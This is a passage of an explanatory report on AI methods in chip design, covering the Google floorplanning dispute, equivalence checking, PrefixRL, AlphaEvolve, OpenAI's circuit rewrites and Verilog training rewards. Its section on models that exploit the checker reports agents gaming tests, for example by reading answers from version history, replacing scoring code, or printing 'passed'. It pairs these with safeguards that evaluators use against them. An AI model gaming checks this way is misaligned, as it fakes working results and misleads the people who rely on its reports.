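The critics have interests too. Chatterjee is seeking damages. Markov had a part in "Stronger Baselines", and the preprint of his review discloses his past job at Synopsys and names Kahng, of the San Diego team, as his doctoral supervisor. Kahng helped to create RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat. His team also needs Cadence's permission to publish the scripts behind its results, but this is a normal condition of using commercial tools and not a sign that Cadence influenced the results.

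Google's size may have discouraged open discussion of its claims. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that some experts did not want to speak openly because Google gives academics so much research money and computing.

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome, so it matters more whether outsiders can check the evidence. Anyone with a licence for the right Cadence software can rerun most of the San Diego experiments, but only Google can rerun the blind study or examine the layouts in its TPUs.

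### Secret circuits and public benchmarks

Google's test blocks are secret and comparisons with commercial software are barred from publication, so each side can dismiss the other's evidence. Google can say that outsiders tested the method on the wrong circuits, and critics can say that Google compared it with competing methods that were badly set up.

Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that everybody in the industry has a "secret sauce", and that public benchmarks exist so researchers can run their private tools on shared circuits and publish only the results. He argues that Google could run the benchmarks itself, and that everyone would be impressed if its method works as described. Vardi argues more narrowly that outsiders can't say Google's claims are wrong, but that Google could have chosen to publish evidence they could check.

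Goldie and colleagues think such tests would prove less than the critics suppose. The open designs mostly use technologies of 28nm or older, where wiring problems differ from those below 7nm. They also point out that Google published results on Ariane and, in a later paper, on contest circuits from 2015, and that anyone may run the released code on other designs. Markov objects that the 2015 circuits have only a handful of macros each. He adds that old circuits remain a fair test of estimated wirelength, because shrinking a layout shortens all its wires in proportion. His argument holds for wirelength but not for crowded wiring, which depends on the technology.

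Tests on public circuits would mainly check the broader claim that the method works on chips in general. According to emails in the complaint, Goldie wrote in September 2020 that the team had no evidence whether it worked beyond Google's AI accelerators, called TPUs. If Google's own engineers won on BlackParrot and MemPool, the San Diego team's larger designs, that would show that the outside tests had put the method at a disadvantage. A loss would weaken the general claim, but Google could still be right about TPUs, on which it trained the system.

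The claim about TPUs needs evidence from TPU blocks, and licences don't prevent Google from publishing some of it. RePlAce is open source and Google has its own annealing program, so Google could report timing and power for both on the 20 blocks from the blind study without revealing the circuits.

Goldie and colleagues ask chip designers to release more open circuits for technologies below 7nm. The San Diego team has since partly met that request by publishing versions of its three designs in an academic 7nm technology. Google could run its fully pre-trained system on these designs without disclosing anything about its own chips, but it had not published any such results by 2026.

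## Rewriting digital circuits under proof of equivalence

Software can only estimate how good a floorplan is, but it can prove whether a circuit with rewritten logic gives the same outputs as the original. A program can therefore look for smaller or faster versions with little risk of changing what the circuit computes. It can still only estimate how much a new version saves.

### How an equivalence check works

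Take a circuit with three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. Its output is

(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

which needs three gates. Two gates are enough for

a AND (b OR c)

The table lists every possible input.

| a | b | c | Output of the three-gate circuit | Output of the two-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
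| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs agree in all eight rows, so the smaller circuit can safely replace the larger one.

Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. Equivalence-checking software instead uses logic to search for an input that makes the two circuits give different results. It connects both circuits to the same inputs, adds gates that output 1 whenever the results differ, and uses a program called a solver to determine whether any input can produce that 1.

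The small example can be checked by hand. If the three-gate circuit outputs 1, then a is 1 and b or c is 1, so the two-gate circuit also outputs 1. If the two-gate circuit outputs 1, the same inputs must be 1, so at least one AND gate in the three-gate circuit outputs 1, and that circuit does too. The outputs therefore never differ. A solver makes similar deductions about circuits with many thousands of gates, and each deduction can rule out a huge group of inputs at once. No known method is fast on every circuit, and multipliers are notoriously hard. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the circuits are equivalent.

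Circuits with registers are harder to compare, because their outputs have to arrive at the right time as well as be correct. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes how a rewrite can cause a fault by removing a register partway through a calculation. The circuit may pass every test in which data flows steadily. But if the next block pauses while new data keeps arriving, the circuit no longer has that register to hold the waiting result, and may lose the result or send it twice. A sequential equivalence check looks for such faults by starting both circuits from their reset state and trying to prove that they behave alike for every permitted sequence of inputs.

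A rewrite that only changes the order of floating-point additions can fail the check, even though the two orders are equal in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format rounds numbers of that size to the nearest multiple of 8.

The proof covers only the circuit's behaviour, not its speed, its power use or whether the wires will fit. It also shows only that the rewrite matches the original, so if the original adder loses a carry on some rare input, an equivalent rewrite will lose it too and still pass.

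An equivalence check removes the crudest form of reward misspecification. A system rewarded only for small area would do best by designing an empty chip. With the check, such designs score nothing, so the reward only has to rank circuits that already work.

### PrefixRL and Nvidia's adders

In 2021 Nvidia presented PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning system for designing adders (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022). Every move the system could make was guaranteed to produce a working adder.

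This is possible because of how adders handle carries. When a person adds two numbers by hand, each column either produces a carry, passes one on, or stops it. The same is true of a block of neighbouring columns. If a block consists of a high part H and a low part L, then

block produces a carry = H produces one OR (H passes one on AND L produces one)

block passes a carry on = H passes one on AND L passes one on

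The result is the same whichever neighbouring blocks are combined first, as with ordinary addition. A four-column circuit can add one column at a time, which takes three combining steps in sequence. It can also combine the two lower columns and the two upper columns at the same time, then, in a second round, combine the lower pair separately with the third column and with the upper pair. This takes four steps but only two rounds, so the circuit is larger but faster.

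A 32-bit adder can be built in far more ways. The simple chain has 31 steps and 31 rounds, while one well-known tree has 80 steps and five rounds. Each of the 465 optional steps can be present or absent, which gives up to 2^465 patterns, or about 10^140, although some of them leave out a step that another step needs. Engineers had worked out a few good patterns by hand over several decades.

PrefixRL starts from a simple pattern and learns to add or remove one step at a time. After each change, the program restores any step the pattern needs to stay correct and turns the pattern into a circuit. Synthesis software then chooses gates from a factory's library and adjusts their sizes, and the program measures the circuit's area and delay. The reward is the improvement in area and delay since the previous change, with weights the researchers set. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes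 the reward slightly differently, as being for meeting the timing target with as little area as possible.

According to Nvidia, the reward comes from the synthesis software because the pattern with the fewest steps may not give the smallest circuit once the software has duplicated some gates, enlarged others and added buffers. Earlier methods could score a pattern by counting its steps and rounds, but the step count would be a proxy much like the one in Google's floorplanning system. Nvidia could avoid the proxy because an adder is tiny, and synthesising one takes far less time than a place-and-route run on a whole block.

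The approach still required a lot of computation. Nvidia used 256 ordinary processors for each GPU and more than 32,000 GPU-hours to train the system for 64-bit adders. If the processors ran throughout, they used about 8.2 million processor-hours, nearly 400 times what the San Diego team used to fine-tune Google's method for BlackParrot at 45nm. A company can justify this for an adder because it copies the design many times across every chip it sells.

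At the same delay, the best adders were up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2% smaller at 64 bits, with savings that varied by delay. Roy and colleagues also trained the system with open-source synthesis software and an open cell library, then rebuilt the adders in an industrial library. The rebuilt adders were smaller and faster than those a commercial tool produced in the same library, so the system had learned more than the quirks of its training software.

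The adders reached production. TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits* quotes Roy's announcement of that figure and reports that the circuits take up 25% less area than ones from commercial design tools with the same speed and function. A GPU repeats the same arithmetic units thousands of times, so there are probably far fewer than 13,000 distinct designs. The 25% applies to the adder, and Nvidia has not published how much area the new circuits save across the whole H100. The H100 sold in very large numbers, so a fault in its basic arithmetic would have been hard to hide.

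### AlphaEvolve and the TPU circuit

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on program code instead of a special representation of adders. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses, including one on a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which does most of the chip's arithmetic.

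AlphaEvolve started from Verilog code that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing its function, and any proposal had to pass Google's verification. AlphaEvolve found a short rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct.

A circuit can carry bits it doesn't need. The sum of two 8-bit numbers never needs more than nine bits, so if the code sets aside 12, the top three are always 0. Removing them doesn't change the result and saves the gates and wires that handled them.

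Google DeepMind gave no figure for the saving and acknowledged that synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, had independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve's change might therefore not have made the finished TPU any smaller or more efficient. Its benefit was cleaner source code earlier in the process, which makes later stages easier to understand. The company said it had included the change in an upcoming TPU, but as with its floorplans, use in a product doesn't show how large the gain was.

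The example also shows why the choice of baseline matters. A rewrite of poor code can look impressive if the comparison stops at the code or uses weak synthesis software. Good software may remove most of the waste from both versions, leaving little difference between the final circuits.

### OpenAI's circuits for Jalapeño

OpenAI used its language models on the arithmetic circuits of Jalapeño, a chip that runs trained AI models for users. The work began in early 2025 with models that are now old. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes the results. The first model was GPT-4o according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, but o3-mini according to 雷峰网.

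The models worked on two parts of the chip: the vector unit, which applies an operation to a list of numbers, and the matrix unit, which multiplies large tables of numbers. Their changes included using different logic for adders and multipliers, sharing hardware between operations, and dividing the work differently between clock cycles.

Such choices can matter a lot in a dot product, the main calculation in a matrix unit. The circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. Adding the products takes 15 additions, which the circuit can do one after another or, by adding in pairs, in four rounds. Each product has 16 bits, and the sums need one more bit after each round. The designer must also decide where to put the register that splits the calculation across two clock cycles.

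| Position of the register | Numbers to store | Bits to store |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additions | 16 of 16 bits | 256 |
| After one round | 8 of 17 bits | 136 |
| After two rounds | 4 of 18 bits | 72 |
| After three rounds | 2 of 19 bits | 38 |

Moving the register from the top row to the third cuts storage by 72%. It also puts two more rounds of addition into the first clock cycle, which may then be too short. Synthesis software normally keeps registers where the code puts them, so it would explore few of these options by itself.

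OpenAI gives two examples from Jalapeño. A new multiplier has about 15% less standard-cell area than the old version and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder saves about the same area and still takes two cycles. The equivalence check for the multiplier needs careful definition because the new version gives the right answer one cycle earlier, so a cycle-by-cycle comparison with the old version would fail. The surrounding logic also has to collect the answer at the new time.

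OpenAI estimates that the models' changes across the chip reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Standard-cell area is one of the more dependable numbers in chip design, because every cell in a factory's library has a known size and the software adds them up. But the figures for the individual circuits come from synthesis, before place and route. Sharing one adder between two tasks, for example, may reduce the gate count yet require long wires and extra buffers to bring in the data. Standard-cell area also excludes memories and empty space. If the two units held 40% of a chip's standard-cell area, the savings would be 4 or 5% of the chip's total standard-cell area.

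OpenAI says it confirmed the improvements while testing the first chips. Those tests can show that the new multiplier gives correct answers at full speed, but they can't measure the 13% because the old circuits were never manufactured for comparison.

### The AMD work and the open-source processors

OpenAI then applied its models to designs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. The models rewrote code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which its engineers had been improving for years. The models used Synopsys chip-design software to check that each change preserved the block's behaviour and to estimate power, performance and area.

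OpenAI reports PPA gains of up to 14% and says the two companies made about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to be manufactured and put others into the production files for later versions. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on an important block of its next flagship processor. According to 雷峰网, engineers often struggle to gain even 1 or 2% on such mature designs, so 14% would be remarkable on a typical block.

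The 14% gain in PPA is hard to interpret, though, because it is the best result, not the average, and OpenAI doesn't break it down. It could mean 14% less area at the same speed and power, or it could be a sum, such as 5% less power, 5% less area and 4% more speed. The claim about a year's progress is also hard to interpret, because the size of that gain depends on how fast AMD would have improved the blocks otherwise.

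For a public test, OpenAI asked five of its models to speed up two open-source 32-bit processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, starting from their existing code. Both processors follow RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. A separate task asked the models to design a core from a written specification. The 9,881 scored runs cover both tasks.

A rewritten core scored zero if it failed a functional check or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise the score combined the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, measured on test programs that the models had not seen, with the clock frequency estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. Suppose the original completes 0.25 instructions per cycle at 300 MHz and the new version completes 0.9 at 200 MHz:

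0.25 × 300 = 75 million instructions a second

0.9 × 200 = 180 million instructions a second

The new version is 2.4 times as fast despite its slower clock. With a budget of about 112,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

An ordinary equivalence check doesn't work for this task, because a faster core finishes its instructions on different cycles from the original. A suitable check has to test whether programs still produce the right results. Unless it proves that the core follows the RISC-V rules in every case, it can find faults only in the cases it runs.

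The reward also leaves out much of what a chip company wants. The area limit is so loose that a model could make the core ten times larger to double its speed without losing any points. This matters especially for PicoRV32, whose designers chose to keep it small and accept about four clock cycles per instruction. It was never optimised the way AMD's GPU is, which left room for a large speed-up. Yosys makes its estimate before place and route, and superficial changes to the code can shift its results. The comparison between models is still informative because they were all scored the same way, but the gains in speed would probably shrink in a real chip.

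| Work | Reported gain | How it was measured | Evidence from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño multiplier | 15% less cell area; one cycle instead of two | Synthesis | Works in the manufactured chip |
| Jalapeño adder | 15% less cell area; still two cycles | Synthesis | Works in the manufactured chip |
| Jalapeño vector unit | About 13% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate | Works in the manufactured chip |
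| Jalapeño matrix unit | About 10% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate | Works in the manufactured chip |
| AMD flagship GPU blocks | Up to 14% in PPA | Synopsys tools | Some changes sent for manufacture; no measurements published |
| AMD next flagship processor | Single-digit percentage in PPA | AMD's own check | None reported |
| PicoRV32 and Ibex | Higher speed scores with newer models | Test programs and Yosys | None |

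### What outsiders can check

PrefixRL's central claim is the easiest for outsiders to check. A prefix pattern fits on a page, a mathematical rule determines whether it is a correct adder, and anyone with synthesis software can measure its area and delay. Most university groups could not afford to repeat the full training. Nvidia's 25% saving is harder to check because the H100's circuits are private.

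OpenAI has not published the circuits from before and after its changes to Jalapeño and AMD's designs. It also hasn't said which kind of equivalence check it ran on AMD's blocks, or how many versions the models tried before finding a good one. To repeat the area comparison, an outside engineer would need both versions of the code and the factory's cell library, which companies keep confidential. AMD was best placed to check the results, since it could run its own tools and had its own product at risk, but its adoption of the changes is stronger evidence that they are correct than that the 14% figure is exact.

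Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory and watched Jalapeño run a benchmark that they maintain. They confirmed that language models running on the chip solved mathematics word problems as accurately as on Nvidia's chips. A serious fault in the arithmetic would probably have shown up in this test, although rare errors might not. OpenAI supplied all of the performance numbers, and Shan and colleagues did not run their full set of tests.

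In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, published in August 2026, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison, because they use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. The result depends on the memory, the network and the software as well as the arithmetic, so an outsider can't tell from it how much the rewritten circuits contributed.

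### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI also credits its models with helping the team finish Jalapeño quickly. The company's nine months run from the first hardware code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference. SemiAnalysis's 16 months start in the middle of 2024, which puts the tape-out in late 2025 and the first hardware code in early 2025, when OpenAI's models began work on the chip.

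If Tom's Hardware's typical 18 to 24 months includes planning, the longer count is the better comparison, and OpenAI saved two to eight months. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, practical design decisions and a very strong team. OpenAI's partner Broadcom, which has long experience turning other companies' designs into physical chips, did the same for this one. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so there is no direct measure of how many months the models saved.

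## Designing digital chips from a written specification

An equivalence check compares a rewritten circuit with a trusted original, so it cannot be used on a new circuit, which has no original. Designers of a new circuit work from a specification, usually in ordinary English. No software can prove that a circuit matches an English description, so engineers turn the specification into tests. Language models that learn to write circuits are also mostly rewarded for passing tests, so a circuit with an error that the tests miss earns the same reward as a correct one.

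### How a wrong design passes its tests

A line of Verilog looks like a line of a computer program but describes a piece of hardware. For example,

`assign sum = a + b;`

describes an adder whose output follows its inputs all the time. Other lines describe registers. All the parts work at once, so a circuit can compute the right values and still fail because one of them arrives a clock tick late.

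Engineers test the code with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a specification asks for the sum of two 8-bit numbers. Each can be as large as 255, so the sum can reach 510, which takes nine bits. If the designer gives the signal `sum` only eight bits, the circuit loses the carry out of the top bit.

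| a | b | Correct sum | Faulty circuit | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 14 | Pass |
| 100 | 27 | 127 | 127 | Pass |
| 127 | 128 | 255 | 255 | Pass |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 44 | Fail |

Without the last row, the faulty circuit passes every test.

Test coverage measures how much of a design the tests reach. The simplest kind counts the lines of code that the tests run, but the adder is a single line, so one test gives 100% coverage. Engineers therefore also list situations that must occur during testing, such as a carry out of the top bit, and count how many have occurred, but the list includes only situations that someone thought of. Coverage also doesn't show whether the expected answers are right. If the person writing the tests assumes that the sum has eight bits, the expected answer in the testbench will be 44.

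Random inputs would expose this fault quickly, because about half of all pairs of 8-bit numbers produce the carry. Ten random tests would miss it about once in a thousand times. Other faults are much harder to hit. For example, a circuit might be meant to output 1 when two 32-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a circuit that always outputs 0 would pass 100,000 random tests about 99.998% of the time.

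### Making training tasks from public code

Training a model on tests takes thousands of specifications, each with a way to check the answers. Chip companies have this material but keep it private. *RSI 的新闭环*, an industry analysis published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), describes startups that build practice environments for AI companies, combining design tasks, tools and scoring. The analysis predicts that these startups will earn money sooner than those designing their own chips, because chip companies may treat the latter as rivals and refuse to share data with them.

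Researchers without access to private designs start from public code. For *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub. Most had no usable specification, so the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write a description of each one. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote new Verilog from the description alone. If the new code behaved like the original, the description had probably captured what the circuit does, and the researchers could use the original as the reference answer.

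They first removed tasks that small models could already solve, code that synthesis software could not process, and anything too similar to the benchmarks they planned to use. They then trained a small model on the remaining 87,000 examples to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code. For reinforcement learning, they kept only tasks where DeepSeek-R1's code matched the original, and dropped those that the small model now solved in all five attempts. This left about 3,100 tasks, or 2% of the original collection.

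Zhu and colleagues prove that if the round trip always preserves a circuit's behaviour, both translations must be correct. The proof assumes a perfect check and translators that never err when they are certain, so it supports the method but doesn't guarantee that any single task is correct. The round trip also doesn't test whether the original design was good. If a programmer's adder dropped the carry and the description mentioned an 8-bit result, the faulty adder would become the reference answer. Only tasks that DeepSeek-R1 solved were kept, so the collection contains none that were too hard for it. Descriptions written from finished code probably also differ from real specifications, which engineers write before the circuit exists and which often leave things out.

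### Random simulation as the reward

Zhu and colleagues base their reward on simulating the model's circuit and the reference circuit with random inputs. They call this an equivalence check, but it does not prove that the circuits are equivalent. Software first reads the reference code to find its inputs, outputs, clock and reset, the signal that puts a circuit's registers into a known starting state. It then tests circuits without registers on 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. It usually tests circuits with registers on 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with a normal reset, and another 100 of the same length with resets at random moments. The reward is 1 if the model's answer has the required format and every output matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

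The check takes little compute, since 32 parallel simulations test 15 designs a second. Training took about 2,656 GPU-hours in total, roughly a twelfth of what Nvidia used for its 64-bit adders, though the GPUs may not be comparable.

To measure how many errors the check misses, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to insert subtle faults into correct circuits with registers. The check caught 65% of the faults, compared with 40% for a testbench written by DeepSeek-V3. The check wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct circuits, compared with 7.6% for the testbench.

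Suppose a model writes 100 designs, of which 60 are correct and 40 have subtle faults. If the check catches 65% of the faulty designs, it passes 14 of them along with nearly all of the correct ones, so about 19% of the rewarded designs are wrong. With the model-written testbench, the share would be about 30%. Both shares would probably be lower in real training, because many of a small model's mistakes are crude and easy to catch. Some of the inserted faults may also have left the circuit's behaviour unchanged, in which case the check was right to pass them.

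The reward still improved the model. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that passed the tests in two public benchmarks, VerilogEval v2 and RTLLM v1.1.

| Model | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2 | 57.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, about 100 times larger | 77.5 | 64.8 |

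Imitation produced most of the improvement on both benchmarks. On RTLLM, reinforcement learning then made the small model outperform its teacher, which imitation alone would be unlikely to do. Both benchmarks test designs by simulation, so a design that passes may still contain faults that the testbenches miss.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on reference answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written but that had not gone through the round-trip check. Its reward stayed lower throughout training, which they take as evidence that correct references matter. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a correct design gets a low reward when the reference is wrong. Comparing the models' benchmark scores would be fairer.

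*ChipSeek* (2025) describes a reward that also covers PPA. The system checks that the code is valid Verilog, then that it works, and then runs the slower tools that estimate its speed, power and area, stopping if a design fails a check. If the three checks took 0.1, 1 and 30 seconds, and 600 of 1,000 designs were valid and 300 of those worked, stopping at the first failure would take 9,700 seconds, compared with 31,100 for running every check on every design. The researchers used 29,127 examples for imitation and 8,453 for reinforcement learning.

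Another approach replaces the tests with a learned reward model. *VERIRL* (2025) trains one to score the correctness of Verilog directly, so training doesn't depend on a testbench for every task. However, the reward model can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to write code that gets undeservedly high scores. *VERIRL* later uses the trained model to generate 39,000 further examples, keeping those that pass more than 80% of their tests. A pass rate like that can be misleading in hardware, since the comparator that always outputs 0 would pass almost 100% of its tests.

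### Can models write the tests?

Zhu and colleagues started from finished code, so they could compare each answer with a reference circuit. The designers of a new chip have to write the testbench from the specification, including a reference model, a separate program that predicts the right output for every input. *DVBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by running tools and reacting to the results, can write such testbenches. The agents write them in the style of the Universal Verification Methodology, the industry standard, and can revise their work after reading the simulator's reports.

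The published percentages imply 95 tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the company's coding agent Codex, they correspond to the following counts.

| Requirement | Tasks met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 | 100% |
| It also accepts a design known to be correct | 90 | 94.7% |
| Its reference model also predicts every output correctly in an independent test | 64 | 67% |
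| It succeeds end to end, including exposing faults | 20 | 21.1% |

A testbench that accepts a correct design may still be useless, since an empty one would accept it too. In 26 of the 90 cases, the agent's testbench accepted the correct design but the reference model made wrong predictions in the independent test. The same agent wrote both the inputs and the predictions, so it could easily leave out inputs that would have exposed its misunderstanding. The same problem arises when one model writes both a design and its tests, because a misreading of the specification will appear in both and the tests will pass.

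### Models that exploit the checker

A model can also earn a reward by cheating on the check instead of doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists documented software cases in which agents that were supposed to fix bugs found the answers in a project's version history, and others replaced parts of the program that scored them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for hardware code.

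Verilog designs can also pass tests without being correct. A design can print messages and read files during simulation, so it could print the word "passed", which a weak checker might accept, or read the expected answers from disk. Simulators also execute lines that synthesis software ignores, so a design might work in simulation but not as a manufactured chip. Converting the code into gates and testing those prevents many of these problems, and storing the expected answers where the design can't read them prevents others.

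*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark for photonic chips, which guide light instead of electric current, is an example of careful evaluation. It runs the agents and the evaluation software in separate containers (isolated software environments), checks that the evaluation rejects deliberately invalid designs, and recomputes the scores independently. It also tested agents on two versions of a task that openly encouraged them to attack the evaluator.

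Eleven agent set-ups submitted 176 designs, and 107 passed the final evaluation. GPT-6 Astra passed all 16 tasks, while the other ten set-ups passed 57% on average. An average across many agents can therefore understate what the best one can do.

A model can learn the wrong thing without attacking the checker. If a training task asks for a 32-bit equality comparator and the tests are random, a model that tries a circuit that always outputs 0 will almost always get the full reward. A correct comparator would get the same reward, so training wouldn't teach the model to prefer it.

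### From a specification to a layout

Most training and testing of this kind ends with working Verilog. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tests the whole route from a specification to a physical layout, with 24 digital and nine analog tasks. For a digital task, the agent chooses how to organise the circuit, writes the code and runs the software that turns it into a layout. For an analog task, it chooses the type of circuit and the size of each component.

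Separate programs then check the files the agent submits. They run functional tests, check the layout against physical rules, and estimate a digital circuit's timing and power from its finished layout. For analog circuits, they run a simulation that includes the unwanted electrical effects of the wires. A submission qualifies only if it meets all the requirements, so a processor that computes correctly still fails if two of its wires are wrongly touching.

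Six agents completed 396 runs, an average of two per agent on each task. In the final submissions, 25.0% of digital designs and 35.2% of analog designs qualified. If every agent ran every task twice, that is 72 of 288 digital designs and 38 of 108 analog ones. The gap is weak evidence that analog design is easier for agents, because there were only nine analog tasks and they may have differed in difficulty from the digital ones.

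An agent can be likely to meet each requirement but unlikely to meet all of them. If it had a 70% chance of meeting each of four independent requirements, it would meet all four only 24% of the time. In chip design the requirements also interact, so a change made to meet one can cause the design to fail another.

Wong traces the failures to several difficulties. Agents had trouble accounting for how a choice at one stage affects later ones. For example, an agent might add gates to speed up a multiplier, then find that the wires no longer fit. Some agents reached a valid design but failed to keep it, or gave up improvements they had already made. When the checks identified a fault, agents often could not repair it.

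Losing a valid design is the easiest of these failures to prevent. Ordinary software could save every version that passes the checks and submit the best one, whatever the agent did afterwards. This would help only if the agent could run checks close to the final ones, and it wouldn't help runs that never reached a valid design. Problems caused by interactions between stages are harder to prevent because an agent discovers them only after slow layout runs.

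Wong also introduces Optimization Trajectory Quality, a score for how efficiently an agent improves its design. It averages the quality of the best verified design so far, relative to a baseline, over the computing work the agent uses. It then lowers this average according to the share of saved versions that failed the checks.

Suppose two agents both reach a final quality of 1.2, one after 10% of the work and the other after 90%, and neither has a valid design before that. Their averages over the whole run are 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. If half of the faster agent's saved versions failed and the score is the average multiplied by the pass rate, its score falls to 0.54, which is still well above 0.12. This score suits a company that pays for every hour of design software, but final quality matters more to a company that only wants the best final chip. Wong reports that the successful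 runs made substantial gains in final quality, both by reorganising circuits and by improving their layouts.

The best score on another recent benchmark was also low, at 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The agent that earned it used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. ChipAgents sells AI tools for chip design, so it benefits if customers believe general-purpose models need help, but Wong's independent checks are consistent with this result.

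### Processors from a page of text

Processors are unusually well suited to design from a specification, because a public standard defines what each instruction must do. For RISC-V, a free program called Spike simulates a processor and serves as the standard's reference. Engineers can run the same software on Spike and on a simulation of a new processor and compare the results, which lets them check the new design against a trusted reference even though no earlier circuit exists.

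The basic 32-bit version of RISC-V has 40 instructions, which a short program can test one by one. But most processors start an instruction before the previous one has finished, and an instruction may need a result that isn't ready yet. Errors in handling this appear only when instructions are run in combination. There are 1,600 ordered pairs of instructions and 64,000 ordered triples, before counting the different registers and values they might use.

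TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes VerCore, a processor core that Design Conductor designed in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. Design Conductor is a program that directs language models through a long task. It worked without human help and produced a GDSII file, the format companies use to send chip layouts to factories. Simulation tests against Spike, a RISC-V simulator, supported the design. TechSpot compares VerCore's estimated speed with that of an entry-level Intel processor about 15 years old.

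The 219-word specification was enough only because the far longer RISC-V standard supplied most of the requirements. The language models' training data probably also included many open RISC-V cores. A company that wants an entirely new kind of circuit has no such standard to rely on. VerCore's makers have not manufactured it, and they could not do so from this layout because it uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7nm technology that no factory uses.

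OpenAI set its models a similar task in the tests that also covered PicoRV32 and Ibex. Those two processors already existed, so a model could always return to working code. When a model starts with only a specification, it has to get every instruction right before any gain in speed counts, and faults may come from misreading the text as well as from coding errors. This is closer to an engineer's job on a new chip, though here too the public standard makes checking much easier than usual.

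A startup had AI agents design a new processor architecture, Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple core that executes instructions strictly in order. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, it did 3.83 times as much. The tuning therefore probably accounts for part of the higher figure, and the lower one is the better guide to how the processor would perform on new software. Both figures come from tests before manufacture, and work per watt is hard to estimate without a manufactured chip.

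At least one processor core that a machine designed from scratch has been manufactured, though a language model didn't write it. *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* describes a search program that produced a 32-bit RISC-V processor in five hours. The program built logic to reproduce examples of inputs with their correct outputs, without any Verilog or written specification. The researchers reported that the manufactured processor ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 80486SX, a chip from 1991.

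They put the design's accuracy above 99.99999999999%, which allows up to one error in 10 trillion. If that limit applied to each instruction, a processor running a billion instructions a second could make a mistake about every three hours. Booting Linux would probably not reveal an error that rare.

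## Analog and radio circuits trained in simulation and measured on the bench

A processor's result is either right or wrong, so engineers can check it against a trusted program such as Spike. An analog circuit works with voltages that vary continuously, so its output is never exactly right and an equivalence check can't prove it correct. An amplifier meant to make a signal 100 times larger might make it 99.7 times larger and add some noise, and the engineer has to decide how much error the product can tolerate. But analog circuits are small, so simulators can calculate their behaviour in detail, and a company or university can afford to build and measure a few of them.

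### Simulation before and after layout

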